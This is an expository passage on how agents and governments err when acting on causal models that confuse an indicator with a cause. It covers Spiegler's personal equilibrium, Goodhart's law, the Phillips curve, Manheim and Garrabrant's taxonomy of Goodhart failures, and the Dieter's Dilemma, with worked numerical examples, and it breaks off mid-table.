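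The reply depends on how well the agent knows itself. Suppose a broker now offers the agent 1 point for each push. Suppose also that damp air makes the agent restless, which leads it to trade more, and that it has never noticed this. Looking back at days when the index fell, the agent finds that it accepted the offer on half of them. It rained on 80% of the days when it accepted and 20% of the days when it refused. An evidential agent would now compare accepting the offer and carrying the umbrella (1 − 4 = −3) with refusing and leaving the umbrella at home (−2), and it would refuse.

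But refusing has no effect on the weather, so if the agent follows its calculation and refuses every time, its refusals no longer coincide with dry weather. It rains on half of those days, and the agent gets −5. Had it taken the money every time and carried the umbrella, it would have got −3. An agent that noticed its own restlessness could condition on it and avoid the mistake, as Eells would recommend. Causal decision theory avoids the mistake without introspection, by treating the choice as an intervention with no prior causes. *Dependency Equilibria*, a paper on game theory, identifies this treatment of choice as the theory's distinctive feature. The treatment is an idealisation, since the agent's choices do have causes, but it is useful here.

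A more ordinary difficulty is that the agent may never have pushed the index before. The diary then has no figure for the probability of rain given a fall and a push. The agent could use the 0.5 from days when the index fell and nobody interfered, or the 0.1 from days when the index rose by itself. Choosing between them means deciding whether the push affects the weather, which is the causal question again. The evidential reply therefore works best for acts with a long record, taken by an agent that knows why it took them. For a new act, the agent has to rely on some model of how the act is connected to the outcome.

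### Judging an action through a wrong graph

Given a causal graph and some data, an agent can predict the effects of an action it has never tried. Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, set out the procedure, which follows Pearl. The agent fixes its action, takes the probability of every other variable given that variable's direct causes in the graph, and multiplies these together. If the umbrella agent's graph runs from push to index to rain, the prediction is

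P(rain | do(push)) = Σ P(index | push) × P(rain | index), summed over the values of the index

A push always makes the index rise, and rain follows a rise with probability 0.1, so the agent predicts a 0.1 probability of rain after a push. Each number in the calculation is correct, but the agent combines them using the wrong causal graph.

Ellis and Thysen use a simulated dataset to show how much can depend on the graph. A doctor considering a drug that reduces amyloid plaque in the brain has records of 80 patients. Some have Alzheimer's disease, and some also have neurofibrillary tangles, another marker of the disease.

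| Group | Healthy among those without plaque | Healthy among those with plaque |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without tangles | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Patients with tangles | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Overall, 50% of patients without plaque are healthy, compared with 40% of those with it. A doctor who thinks that plaque causes both tangles and ill health will prescribe the drug based on these figures. But within each group, with tangles or without, patients who have plaque are healthier. A doctor who thinks that tangles come first, and cause both plaque and ill health, will compare patients within each group and average the results equally, since half of the patients have tangles. If the drug removed plaque completely, this doctor would expect it to cut the share of healthy patients from 45% to 40%. Both doctors have read the table correctly, and more data of the same kind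 wouldn't settle their disagreement.

An agent needs exactly the right causal graph to predict the effect of every possible intervention correctly, whatever the probabilities. Ambuehl and colleagues point out that a graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one isn't enough, even though it makes the same forecasts. But most agents can only do a few things and care about a few outcomes, so they might not need the exact graph.

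*Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2016) identifies when an agent whose causal graph may be wrong is still sure to be right about how its action affects the variables its payoff depends on. This holds if and only if the action and those variables together form an "ancestral clique" in the agent's graph or in a Markov equivalent one. A clique is a set of variables with an arrow between every pair, and it is ancestral if it also contains all the direct causes of its members. The agent must also act before seeing any of the other variables.

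Suppose, then, that the agent decides whether to push before the market opens, and that its payoff depends on the push and the rain.

| The agent's graph | Do push and rain form an ancestral clique? | Belief about the effect of a push on rain |
|---|---|---|
| Push → index → rain | No, they have no arrow between them | Can be wrong |
| Push → rain ← index | No, the index is a cause of rain and is not in the set | Can be wrong |
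| Index ← push → rain | Yes | Always right |
| Push → index → rain, plus push → rain | Yes, in the equivalent graph with rain → index | Always right |

The last graph still wrongly shows the index causing rain. This error does no harm because the graph also has an arrow from push to rain, so the agent looks at how often it rains after a push and finds that the benefit it expected isn't there. The agent in the first row is harmed because it is certain that pushing can affect the rain only through the index, so it has no reason to check.

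The requirement to act before seeing anything matters too. If the agent pushes the index up only after a fall, its records will show rain on 50% of the days when it pushed and 10% of the days when it didn't. An agent using the third graph would conclude that pushing the index up causes rain.

Governments could make the same mistake as the agent in the first row. *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler 2014), the working paper behind Spiegler's article, gives an example in which growth is high half the time whatever the government does, and public debt is high only when the government spends freely and growth is low. Low growth therefore causes debt, but the government thinks debt causes low growth. While it spends freely, it sees high debt whenever growth is low and low debt whenever growth is high. It knows that austerity would keep debt low, so it expects austerity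 to guarantee high growth.

Suppose the government values its spending programmes at 1 and high growth at 3. It expects 3 from austerity and 2.5 from spending, so it makes the cuts. Growth is still high only half the time, so the government gets 1.5 on average and has given up its programmes without making high growth more likely.

### How large the imagined effect can be

Spiegler's condition identifies when an agent can be wrong, but not by how much. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019), an earlier version of the paper on false correlations mentioned above, derives a limit on the error for models made of linear equations. The motivating example is a drug company that wants to show that a new drug improves ten-year survival. Measuring this directly would take ten years, so the company multiplies the correlation between the dose and a biomarker, which it can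 measure now, by the correlation between that biomarker and survival in old data.

Suppose that the dose and survival are in fact uncorrelated. Let a be the correlation between dose and biomarker, and b the correlation between biomarker and survival. The dose accounts for a share a² of the variation in the biomarker, and survival accounts for a share b². Because dose and survival are uncorrelated, these shares don't overlap, so they can't add up to more than 1. The square (a − b)² is never negative, which means that

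2ab ≤ a² + b² ≤ 1

and so the company's estimate, ab, can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 when a and b are both about 0.71, as in the earlier example of the taxi fares.

In a model that treats a correlated indicator as a cause, a correlation of 0.5 means that raising the action by one standard deviation seems to raise the outcome by half a standard deviation. An agent using this model would give up as much as that improvement is worth, but the outcome would not improve.

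Longer chains allow larger errors. If the true correlation between the first and last variables is r, the most that a chain of n variables can suggest is

[cos(arccos(r) / (n − 1))]ⁿ⁻¹

The formula treats a correlation as the cosine of an angle. Uncorrelated variables are at 90 degrees, and each variable added to the chain divides the angle into smaller steps. The cosine of a small angle is so close to 1 that the product of many of them stays high. When r is zero, the limit is 0.5 for three variables, 0.65 for four, 0.73 for five and 0.87 for ten, and it approaches 1 as the chain grows. A harmful action can also look helpful, because multiplying the correlations along a chain of five variables can give +0.56 when the true correlation is −0.5.

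These are worst cases that a randomly chosen biomarker would rarely approach, but people don't choose biomarkers at random. Eliaz and colleagues tried the three-variable model on World Health Organization data, picking two variables with almost no correlation and searching for the intermediate variable that made them look most related. The false correlation was modest with ten candidates and approached 0.5 with hundreds. For example, urban population and liver cancer deaths among men have a correlation of 0.05 across countries. Putting coal consumption between them raises the estimated correlation to 0.43 and makes pollution seem a plausible explanation.

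Adding a direct arrow from action to outcome doesn't always help. In the graph where action and indicator are separate causes of the outcome (second row of the table above), the false correlation can reach 0.71 because the agent ignores its action's effect on the indicator. Econometricians call an indicator misused this way a "bad control". When the correlation is that high, the model also implies an implausibly large variance for the outcome, which a careful reader would notice.

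As with the taxi fares, comparing the first and last variables directly would expose the error. But people mostly use chains when they have no records of both variables together, because the action is new or its results are years away.

### Agents that cope with a changing world

The argument so far concerns agents that try to change something. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that agents need causal knowledge to perform well after a wide range of changes to their environment, even if they only respond to the world, as when deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

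Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision. Its payoff depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Someone may first intervene on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a set amount, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred. They showed that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, an outsider who sees only its choices can work out the true causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that influences the payoff.

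In the umbrella example, the method is to tell the agent that a stranger has forced the index down, then observe whether it carries the umbrella. If the agent thinks the index causes rain, it will put the chance of rain at 0.5 and carry the umbrella. If it thinks the season moves both, it will put the chance at 0.3 and leave the umbrella at home. This one choice distinguishes the two graphs, which years of diary entries could not do.

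The outsider can then measure the probability the agent assigns to rain. The outsider tells the agent that the stranger will also make it rain with probability q, and raises q until the agent changes its decision. An agent that puts the ordinary chance of rain at 0.3 switches to carrying the umbrella when q passes 1/7, because the overall chance of rain is then 1/7 + 6/7 × 0.3 = 0.4. The outsider can therefore calculate the 0.3 from the value of q at which the agent switches. The proof extends this idea to any number of variables.

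The theorem has exceptions, but they require probabilities so finely tuned that they would almost never arise by chance. The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment. If someone should carry an umbrella whatever the weather, carrying one doesn't show that they understand anything about the weather.

Real agents aren't optimal, so Richens and Everitt proved a second version for agents whose loss (they call it "regret") stays within some limit after every change. The outsider can then recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the limit when the limit is small. The model may omit weak causal links. In the umbrella case, if someone forces the index down, an agent that wrongly thinks the index causes rain carries an umbrella it doesn't need and loses 1 point. It loses nothing if someone forces the index up. If the limit were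 1 point or more, this agent would stay within it despite having the wrong causal graph. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its loss low after such changes.

Ambuehl and colleagues take the theorem to show that causal models are often necessary for approximately optimal decisions. That is fair for agents that face interventions on every relevant variable, in every combination, but an agent living in one stable climate may never meet any of them. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the case for relying on a stable correlation. It does add to the example of the barometer on the mountain by implying that no rule of thumb can replace causal knowledge if the agent must handle all of these interventions.

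It's also debatable whether an agent has "learned" a causal model just because an outsider could reconstruct one from its choices. The proof concerns what the agent would do and doesn't show how it decides.

A larger gap is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that matters to its payoff. This assumption holds for carrying an umbrella but not for pushing the index in the hope of changing the weather, at least if the proof is meant to cover the possibility that pushing works. Richens and Everitt state that their theorems exclude tasks in which an action affects the payoff by changing the state of the world.

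*General agents contain world models* (2025) takes up such tasks, studying agents that must achieve many different goals in one environment. It shows how to recover from their behaviour the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to know these probabilities. An agent with many goals does not need to know the causal relation between two variables at the same moment, either. It could achieve all its goals without learning whether today's index affects today's rain, as long as it knew what tomorrow would be like if it pushed the index.

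## The view that relying on an indicator destroys it

In the umbrella example, pushing the index up makes that day's reading unreliable, but the index is as reliable as before on days when the agent leaves it alone. On a more pessimistic view, real indicators are more fragile, because a correlation tends to break down once people use it to control something.

Economists call this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*. Radix UK's *Big data* reports him as saying that he is better known for this "throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of more serious articles.

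### What happened to the money statistics

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England used equations to predict how much money companies and households would hold from incomes, prices and interest rates. The equations fitted data from the 1960s well enough for one Bank paper to recommend them as a guide for policy. In 1971 the Bank introduced Competition and Credit Control, a reform that removed the ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel through which the main banks had fixed their interest rates. The Bank meant to control credit through market interest rates instead.

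In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 and checked them against the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew significantly faster than predicted in eight of the ten. In one quarter of 1973, the equation for companies' holdings was wrong by more than 11%, over five times its standard error. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had significant errors in only two quarters.

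Hacche argued that the reform had led banks to begin competing for large deposits and issuing certificates of deposit, which gave companies a new reason to keep money in banks. When Hacche added the interest rate on these certificates to the equations, the growth of M3 became easier to explain. The old correlation had depended on rules that the Bank had abolished.

This fits "control purposes" less well than the law's reputation suggests, since the Bank broke the relationship by reforming the banks, not by acting on M3. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, recalls problems that fit better. One method of control was to make banks hold a minimum ratio of liquid assets and then squeeze the supply of those assets. But banks could create more of them by adjusting their interest rates so that customers borrowed through commercial bills, which counted as liquid, instead of ordinary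 loans. Under the earlier ceilings, the prospect of tighter controls had also encouraged customers to draw on their agreed overdrafts early, which increased the lending the controls were supposed to limit. At the end of 1973 the Bank partly returned to direct controls.

### The Lucas critique and Campbell's law

The economist Robert Lucas published a related argument in 1976. Government advisers estimated equations for how people behave, held those equations fixed, and looked for the policy that gave the best results. Lucas objected that people's behaviour is partly a response to policy, so a new policy would change the equations. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *The Rise and Fall of U.S. Inflation*, he conceded that the models forecast well, but argued that good forecasts are no evidence that a model will still hold after a policy change.

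Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, is about people who have something to gain from a good score. As Manheim and Garrabrant quote it, the more that people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for them. Students then ask pointless questions, and the class learns less than before.

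Goodhart's remark describes a statistical failure but does not explain its cause. Lucas gives a cause that involves no cheating, since people can respond sensibly to a policy without knowing which indicator the government is watching. In Campbell's law, people know which indicator is being watched, and the damage affects the activity being measured as well as the statistics.

Traders, unlike clouds, might react to the umbrella agent's use of the index. If they learned that the agent buys after every fall, they would buy first to sell to it at a profit. Falls would then become rarer and less related to the weather, even on days when the agent did nothing.

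### The Phillips curve as a lever

The most fully worked policy case is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In 1960, the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found this pattern in US data and suggested that policymakers could accept more inflation to get less unemployment. QuantEcon points out that they warned on the next page that the curve would not keep its shape in the long run. Sargent and Söderström's *The conquest of American inflation* (2000) reports that inflation then rose, but unemployment did not fall on average.

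Thomas Sargent's book of the same name models a government that makes this mistake. Write U for unemployment, y for inflation and x for the inflation the public expects, all in per cent. With the numbers in QuantEcon's *The Credibility Problem*, unemployment and the government's payoff are

U = 5 − (y − x)

payoff = −½(U² + y²)

Inflation reduces unemployment only if it is higher than people expected. When expectations are correct, unemployment is at what economists call its natural rate, 5%. The true causal graph therefore has arrows into unemployment from both actual and expected inflation, and the government's policy affects both. But the government's graph has only one arrow, from inflation to unemployment. In the working paper with the debt example, Spiegler translates Sargent's argument into an error of this kind.

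Suppose inflation has been zero for years, and people expect each year's inflation to match the previous year's. The government knows the current trade-off but doesn't realise that its policy will shift it.

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 0 | 0 | 5 | −12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −6.25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | −14.1 |
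| 3 | 3.75 | 4.4 | 4.4 | −19.1 |
| Eventually | 5 | 5 | 5 | −25 |

In the first year, the policy gives a better payoff than zero inflation could sustain. By the end, unemployment is back where it started, but the country now has 5% inflation. The government's payoff is then 12.5 a year lower than if it had kept inflation at zero.

New data won't necessarily correct it. No government controls inflation exactly, and in this model each point of unexpected inflation reduces unemployment by one point. A government in the bottom row that regresses unemployment on inflation will therefore estimate U = 10 − y. On that estimate, zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment and a payoff of −50, so −25 looks like the best the government can do. Sargent calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the policy generates data that support the belief behind it.

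The loss also depends on how the government estimates the curve. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* considers a government that regresses inflation on unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment. The government therefore mistakes changes in unemployment that are unrelated to inflation for movements along the curve. With the lecture's numbers, it estimates U = 25 − 2y, so each point of inflation seems to reduce unemployment by two points. It chooses 10% inflation, but unemployment is still 5%, which leaves the government with a payoff of −62.5 and a loss of 50.

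The false belief isn't responsible for all of this. A government that understood expectations perfectly, but set inflation after the public had formed them, would also end up at 5%, because a little extra inflation would reduce unemployment once expectations were fixed. The loss of 12.5 can therefore come from either a wrong causal graph or an inability to make binding promises. In the version with 10% inflation, the other 37.5 comes from misreading the data. The correlation never collapses here, since unexpected inflation reduces unemployment throughout, even as the position of the curve shifts.

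The obvious way to check an indicator is to measure the outcome directly. This worked for Hacche, who could compare predicted with actual holdings of money. But the government Sargent describes constantly observes unemployment and learns nothing useful from it, because it never keeps inflation at zero long enough to change what people expect. In other cases the outcome arrives too late to help, as in Manheim's example of education, whose aims include a satisfying life and an informed citizenry.

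Whether the model explains American history is less certain. Sargent deliberately set aside other explanations, such as unusual supply shocks. Sargent, Williams and Zha estimated a version in which shocks in the 1970s made the Federal Reserve misjudge the trade-off, and its beliefs then changed enough by the early 1980s to account for the fall in inflation under chairman Paul Volcker. Sargent and Söderström also describe a simulated government that gives more weight to recent data. In the simulation, inflation starts near 5%, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time, and then slowly climbs back. A government that fits curves to data and acts on them can apparently make the mistake and also correct it for a while.

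### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways an indicator can stop tracking a goal when people pursue the indicator, and his paper with David Manheim refines them. Regressional failure is the mildest and happens whenever the indicator is imperfect. Picking the highest scores also selects for luck, so the goal turns out lower than the scores suggest. In extremal failure, the high scores lie outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between indicator and goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual link between measured wind and damage no longer holds.

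Adversarial failure occurs only when someone else has different aims. The standard example is a story, which may not be true, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Causal failure is the causal Goodhart described earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into three cases according to where on the graph someone intervenes. The numbers below are invented.

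A teacher might intervene on a shared cause:

first test ← general test-taking skill → second test

Suppose skill accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores on each test and luck for the rest. The two scores have a correlation of 0.75, and a student who is 10 points above average on the first test will typically be 7.5 above average on the second. If the teacher's coaching halves the differences in skill between students, the correlation drops to about 0.43. If coaching brings everyone to the same level, it drops to zero. Scores on both tests may well have gone up, so the coaching could be worthwhile. But the first test has become a poor predictor of who will do well on the second, so further decisions based on it will be worse.

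An intervention can also fall on an intermediary, somewhere along the chain from goal to indicator:

rain → traders' mood → index

Suppose approaching rain tends to make traders gloomy, which makes the index fall. With the earlier probabilities, it rains after one rise in ten. Now the agent pays for bright lamps on the trading floor, which keep everyone cheerful. The index rises every day, but it still rains on 30% of days, so it now rains after three rises in ten. If the agent keeps trusting the index, it never carries an umbrella and gets −3 a day, compared with −2.5 if it had left the traders alone. It is 0.5 a day worse off, plus whatever it spent on lamps.

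The remaining case is metric manipulation, where someone sets the indicator directly, like the teacher who alters grades:

learning → grade ← teacher's alteration

Suppose that 50 students in a class of 100 have learned the material. All of them pass, and so do 10 others by luck, so a student who passed has an 83% chance of knowing the material. If the teacher changes half of the 40 fails to passes, that chance drops to 62.5%, and if the teacher changes all of them, it drops to 50%. The number of students who know the material stays at 50. Paying to push the index up after it falls is the same kind of intervention.

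None of these requires a false belief. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe people who get the causal graph wrong by overlooking a shared cause, an intermediary, or another cause of the indicator or goal. They argue that these mistakes make regressional and extremal failures worse but don't lead to causal failure as long as nobody intervenes.

If the season affects both the index and the rain, the umbrella agent is overlooking a shared cause. While the agent only reads the index, the main danger is that it will start doing so on a narrower set of days. If it uses the index only in winter, the season no longer varies, and the index no longer predicts rain.

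### Where the indicator sits on the graph

Indicators also differ in their causal relation to the outcome. A parent causes the outcome, a child is an effect of it, and a sibling shares a cause with it. A disconnected indicator has no causal link to it. The umbrella agent thinks the index is a parent of rain, but the correlation in its diary would fit a child or a sibling equally well. If that correlation is a fluke, the index is disconnected.

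Changing an indicator can improve the outcome only if the indicator is a parent of the outcome, and even a parent can mislead someone who relies on it alone. Exercise is good for health, but someone who judged their health entirely by hours of exercise might give up sleep to fit in more. Children and siblings can be excellent evidence until someone changes them in a way that doesn't affect the outcome. Indicators with no causal connection to the outcome are useless even for prediction. Policymakers who react to share prices have a harder time classifying their indicator than the umbrella agent does, because share prices might be a parent, a child and a sibling of the economy at once.

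### Choosing high scores without causing them

If intervening breaks the correlation, one remedy is to select among existing cases. An agent planning a picnic could wait for a day when the index rose by itself. This leaves the causal graph unchanged, so causal failure is impossible, but the agent gives up any chance of improving the weather. Regressional and extremal failures can still occur, as can adversarial failure when the cases are people. Manheim points out that colleges which select for high school grades reward students for taking easier classes. Even if no student changes their behaviour, these colleges may end up with people who care more about grades than about learning.

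In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study mathematically how far selection can go before it stops helping. They write the indicator as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They keep only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold, raise that threshold indefinitely, and distinguish four possible results.

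| Result | Among the selected cases, as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The indicator stays correlated with the goal, and the average goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The average goal approaches its minimum |

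El-Mhamdi and Hoang had assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. If goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, they prove that the result is benign. For a high threshold m, the average goal is close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c the covariance between them. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average goal is about 80% of the threshold, however high the threshold goes. The selected cases are excellent as a group, although the indicator becomes less and less useful for ranking them against each other.

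The condition about variances is important. Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The discrepancy then varies more than the goal and tends to be large when the goal is low. The fraction is −0.25, so choosing higher scores makes the outcome worse.

Selecting for high scores can also fail when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not extremely rare. A very high score is then more likely to reflect a large discrepancy than a large goal value. For example, the biggest one-day rises in a stock index probably have more to do with financial news than with unusually dry air. If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and only the discrepancy has a heavy tail, the result is weak, so selecting for extreme scores is useless but not harmful.

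Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which large discrepancies tend to occur when the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster if the discrepancy's distribution has a thinner tail. At one setting of the tail parameter, each doubling of a high threshold cuts the average goal to a quarter, and with a somewhat thinner tail, each doubling cuts the average to an eighth. This is because when large discrepancies are rarer, only a very low goal can produce one.

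This is one carefully built example, so it shows that strong Goodhart failure is possible, not that it's common. The theorems don't cover agents that set the indicator themselves. They are also hard to apply, because someone who needs an indicator usually can't observe the goal or the discrepancy well enough to know which case applies.

### Making an indicator harder to break

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several indicators of the same goal, but leave the details to future work. A simple calculation suggests that this could help. Suppose the goal and each indicator's discrepancy are all independent normal variables, each with a variance of 4. Only half of a high score on one indicator then reflects the goal. Averaging four indicators reduces the variance of the discrepancy to 1 and raises that share to four-fifths.

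Discrepancies with a common source don't average out like this. As Manheim notes, testing students in more subjects is no protection if they cheat on all the tests. Extra measures can still help by covering things that the original ones left out. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, science and art count for nothing, so even a crude measure of them may stop the school from dropping them. The added complexity makes a rating harder to game, but honest people also find it harder to see what they should be doing.

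Manheim discusses several other ways to make gaming less rewarding. An organisation can keep the measure secret, but people work it out as they see who gets rewarded. It can choose or weight the measures at random, or after everyone has acted, but this can seem unfair and may invite corruption among those who choose. It can also set a threshold instead of rewarding ever higher scores. Salespeople with a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to harass customers than salespeople competing to sell the most. But thresholds can become targets too. When regulators limited the hours airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling them as close to the limit as possible, and Manheim thinks some crews may now be more overworked than before.

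Finally, people can choose indicators that are hard to move. The umbrella agent would give up as many as 3 points to push the index up, so it would leave alone an index that took more than that to push. By this standard, a broad stock index is better than the price of one rarely traded share. But more protection would be needed if the stakes were higher. If the umbrella and the rain both mattered twice as much, the agent would give up as many as 6 points. Choosing a hard-to-move indicator also doesn't protect against people who move it for other reasons. The companies that bought certificates of deposit after 1971 wanted the interest, and they unintentionally disrupted the Bank of England's equations.

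## The view that the agent's own behaviour limits the loss

An agent that mistakes an indicator for a cause and acts on it often weakens the correlation between the indicator and the outcome. Under Goodhart's law, this is a problem because the indicator stops working. But it can also limit the loss, because an agent that sees the weaker correlation has less reason to repeat the mistake.

If the umbrella agent pushes the index up after every fall, its diary gradually fills with rises followed by rain. An agent that keeps its diary up to date will expect less and less benefit from pushing, even if it always believes that the index causes rain. Spiegler built a theory of agents like this, and later work calculates how much of the loss this feedback can remove.

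### Learning from data the agent creates

As in Spiegler's work on forecasting, the agent fits a fixed causal graph to a very long record, but this record contains the agent's own past actions and their results. The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted payoff and adds the result to the record. If the agent used to behave differently, some frequencies in the record will shift, and the action may no longer look best.

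The process can settle only at a personal equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that looks best to the agent when the agent uses its causal graph to interpret the data that behaviour produces. The pattern can be a mixture, such as taking a pill one day in four. The agent must then expect the same payoff from taking the pill as from skipping it, or it would always do one or the other. Spiegler proved that at least one personal equilibrium exists whenever the variables have a finite number of possible values. The definition allows for rare slips, so that the data include a few examples of every action.

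This feedback occurs only if the agent's actions affect the data. An agent that only reads the index and carries an umbrella changes neither the index nor the rain, so its behaviour can't alter its beliefs.

### The Dieter's Dilemma

Spiegler (2017), in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, works through an example called the Dieter's Dilemma. A person is in good health half the time, whatever they do. They can take a dietary supplement that has no effect on their health but does affect a chemical in their blood. The chemical is at an abnormal level only when the person is ill and has not taken the supplement. The true graph is

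supplement → chemical level ← health

but the person believes

supplement → chemical level → health

They have mistaken a symptom for the cause of the disease, and the supplement masks the symptom. Good health adds 1 point a day and taking the supplement subtracts k points, so the best policy is never to take it.

Suppose that k is 0.4 and the person has never taken the supplement. Their level has been normal on every healthy day and abnormal on every sick day, so a normal level seems to guarantee good health. The supplement guarantees a normal level, which they otherwise have only half the time. They therefore expect it to raise their chance of good health from 50% to 100%. That would be worth 0.5 points, more than the supplement costs, so they start taking it.

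Now suppose they take the supplement every day, apart from a rare missed dose. Their level is almost always normal, but they are still ill half the time, so their chance of good health when the level is normal is only 50%. When they miss a dose, the level is abnormal half the time, and they are always ill when it is abnormal. By their reasoning, missing a dose cuts the chance of good health from 50% to 25%. The supplement therefore seems to be worth only 0.25 points, and they stop taking it.

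Between these extremes, let s be the share of days on which they take it. Their level is normal on all healthy days, which are half of the total, and on a share s of the other half. The chance of good health given a normal level is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1 / (1 + s)

The supplement raises the chance of a normal level by 0.5, so its apparent benefit is 1 / (2(1 + s)). This equals the cost when

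s = (1 − 2k) / 2k

If k is 0.4, then s is 0.25, and the person takes the supplement one day in four, losing an average of 0.1 points a day. Someone who learned only from the records of people who never took the supplement would take it every day and lose 0.4 points a day.

| Cost of the supplement | Share of days on which the person takes it | Average daily loss | Daily loss if the data came only from non-users |
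|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 11% | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Feedback lowers the largest possible loss from almost 0.5 to 0.25. It gives no protection when the supplement costs 0.25 or less, because the supplement then looks worthwhile even to someone who takes it every day. It protects most when the supplement is expensive, because a small drop in the apparent benefit is then enough to put the person off. Ambuehl and colleagues add that if the symptom is a less reliable sign of the disease, the person will think the supplement less effective and take it less often.

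The umbrella agent gets similar protection if it records where the index closes each day and whether it rains. Suppose the penalty for a push is 2 points. With no pushes on record, the agent expects to lose 3 points if it pushes and leaves the umbrella at home, and 4 if it carries the umbrella. As pushes accumulate, rain follows closing rises more often. Once the agent has pushed after a third of falls, the chance of rain after a closing rise is 0.2, and the agent expects to lose 4 points either way. Its true loss is then 0.5 points a day, compared with 1.5 if it pushed after every fall. If the penalty is just under 3 points, keeping the record reduces the loss from almost 2 points a day to almost nothing. If the penalty is 1 point, the agent still pushes after every fall and loses 1 point a day, as before.

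The government that blamed low growth on debt is in the same position as the dieter, with austerity in place of the supplement. If it values high growth at 3 and its spending programmes at 1, it makes cuts half the time in personal equilibrium, which reduces its average loss from 1 to 0.5. If it values growth at 4 or more, it can keep making cuts every time. Feedback can also entrench an error, as it did for the government in Sargent's inflation model.

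### Spectators and actors

In the Dieter's Dilemma, the person does less of the wrong thing but still makes a mistake. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* describes a case in which the agent's influence on the indicator can remove the loss completely. The agent observes some initial condition θ, chooses an action a, and wants the action to match an outcome x. Both the outcome and the action then affect an indicator y:

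x = θ − γa + ε

y = x − λa + η

payoff = −(x − a)²

The disturbances ε and η are independent of each other and of θ. All the variables are normal with mean zero. The numbers γ and λ, both between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the action lowers the outcome and the indicator, respectively.

In one of the paper's examples, businesses see how fast the money supply is growing (θ) and make a forecast (a) of inflation (x). Inflation affects employment (y). The forecast does not change inflation, so γ is zero. If λ is 1, inflation raises employment only when it is higher than businesses expected. If λ is 0, expected inflation raises employment as much as unexpected inflation. The businesses wrongly believe that employment is an outside cause of inflation, unrelated to the money supply or to their own forecasts.

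An agent with the right graph would choose a = θ / (1 + γ), which makes the action equal to the expected outcome. The mistaken agent instead works out from its records how x depends on θ, a and y together. Putting the first equation into the second gives

ε + η = y + (λ + γ)a − θ

The records therefore reveal the sum of the disturbances. Let τ be the variance of ε divided by the variance of η. The best estimate of ε is a fixed share of the sum, β = τ / (1 + τ), so the expected value of x given the other three variables is

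θ − γa + β[y + (λ + γ)a − θ]

This would be a correct forecast for someone who had already seen y. The agent has to act before seeing it, and believes that θ and a carry no information about it, so it replaces y with its overall average of zero. The agent then looks for the action that equals its forecast. Setting a equal to the expression above, with y = 0, and solving gives

a = θ / (1 + γ + τ(1 − λ))

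Unless λ is 1, the agent reacts too weakly to θ, because it attributes some of θ's influence to the indicator. The error grows with τ. When τ is large, the indicator predicts the outcome better than θ does, so the agent gives θ little weight.

To find the loss, put the agent's action into the true equation for x. The difference between outcome and action is then

x − a = θ × τ(1 − λ) / (1 + γ + τ(1 − λ)) + ε

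An agent with the right graph would also face ε, so only the first term is due to the mistake. Squaring it and averaging over θ, whose variance is σ_θ², gives an excess loss of

σ_θ² [τ(1 − λ) / (1 + γ + τ(1 − λ))]²

The table shows this loss as a share of σ_θ² when γ is zero.

| Effect of the action on the indicator | τ = 1/4 | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
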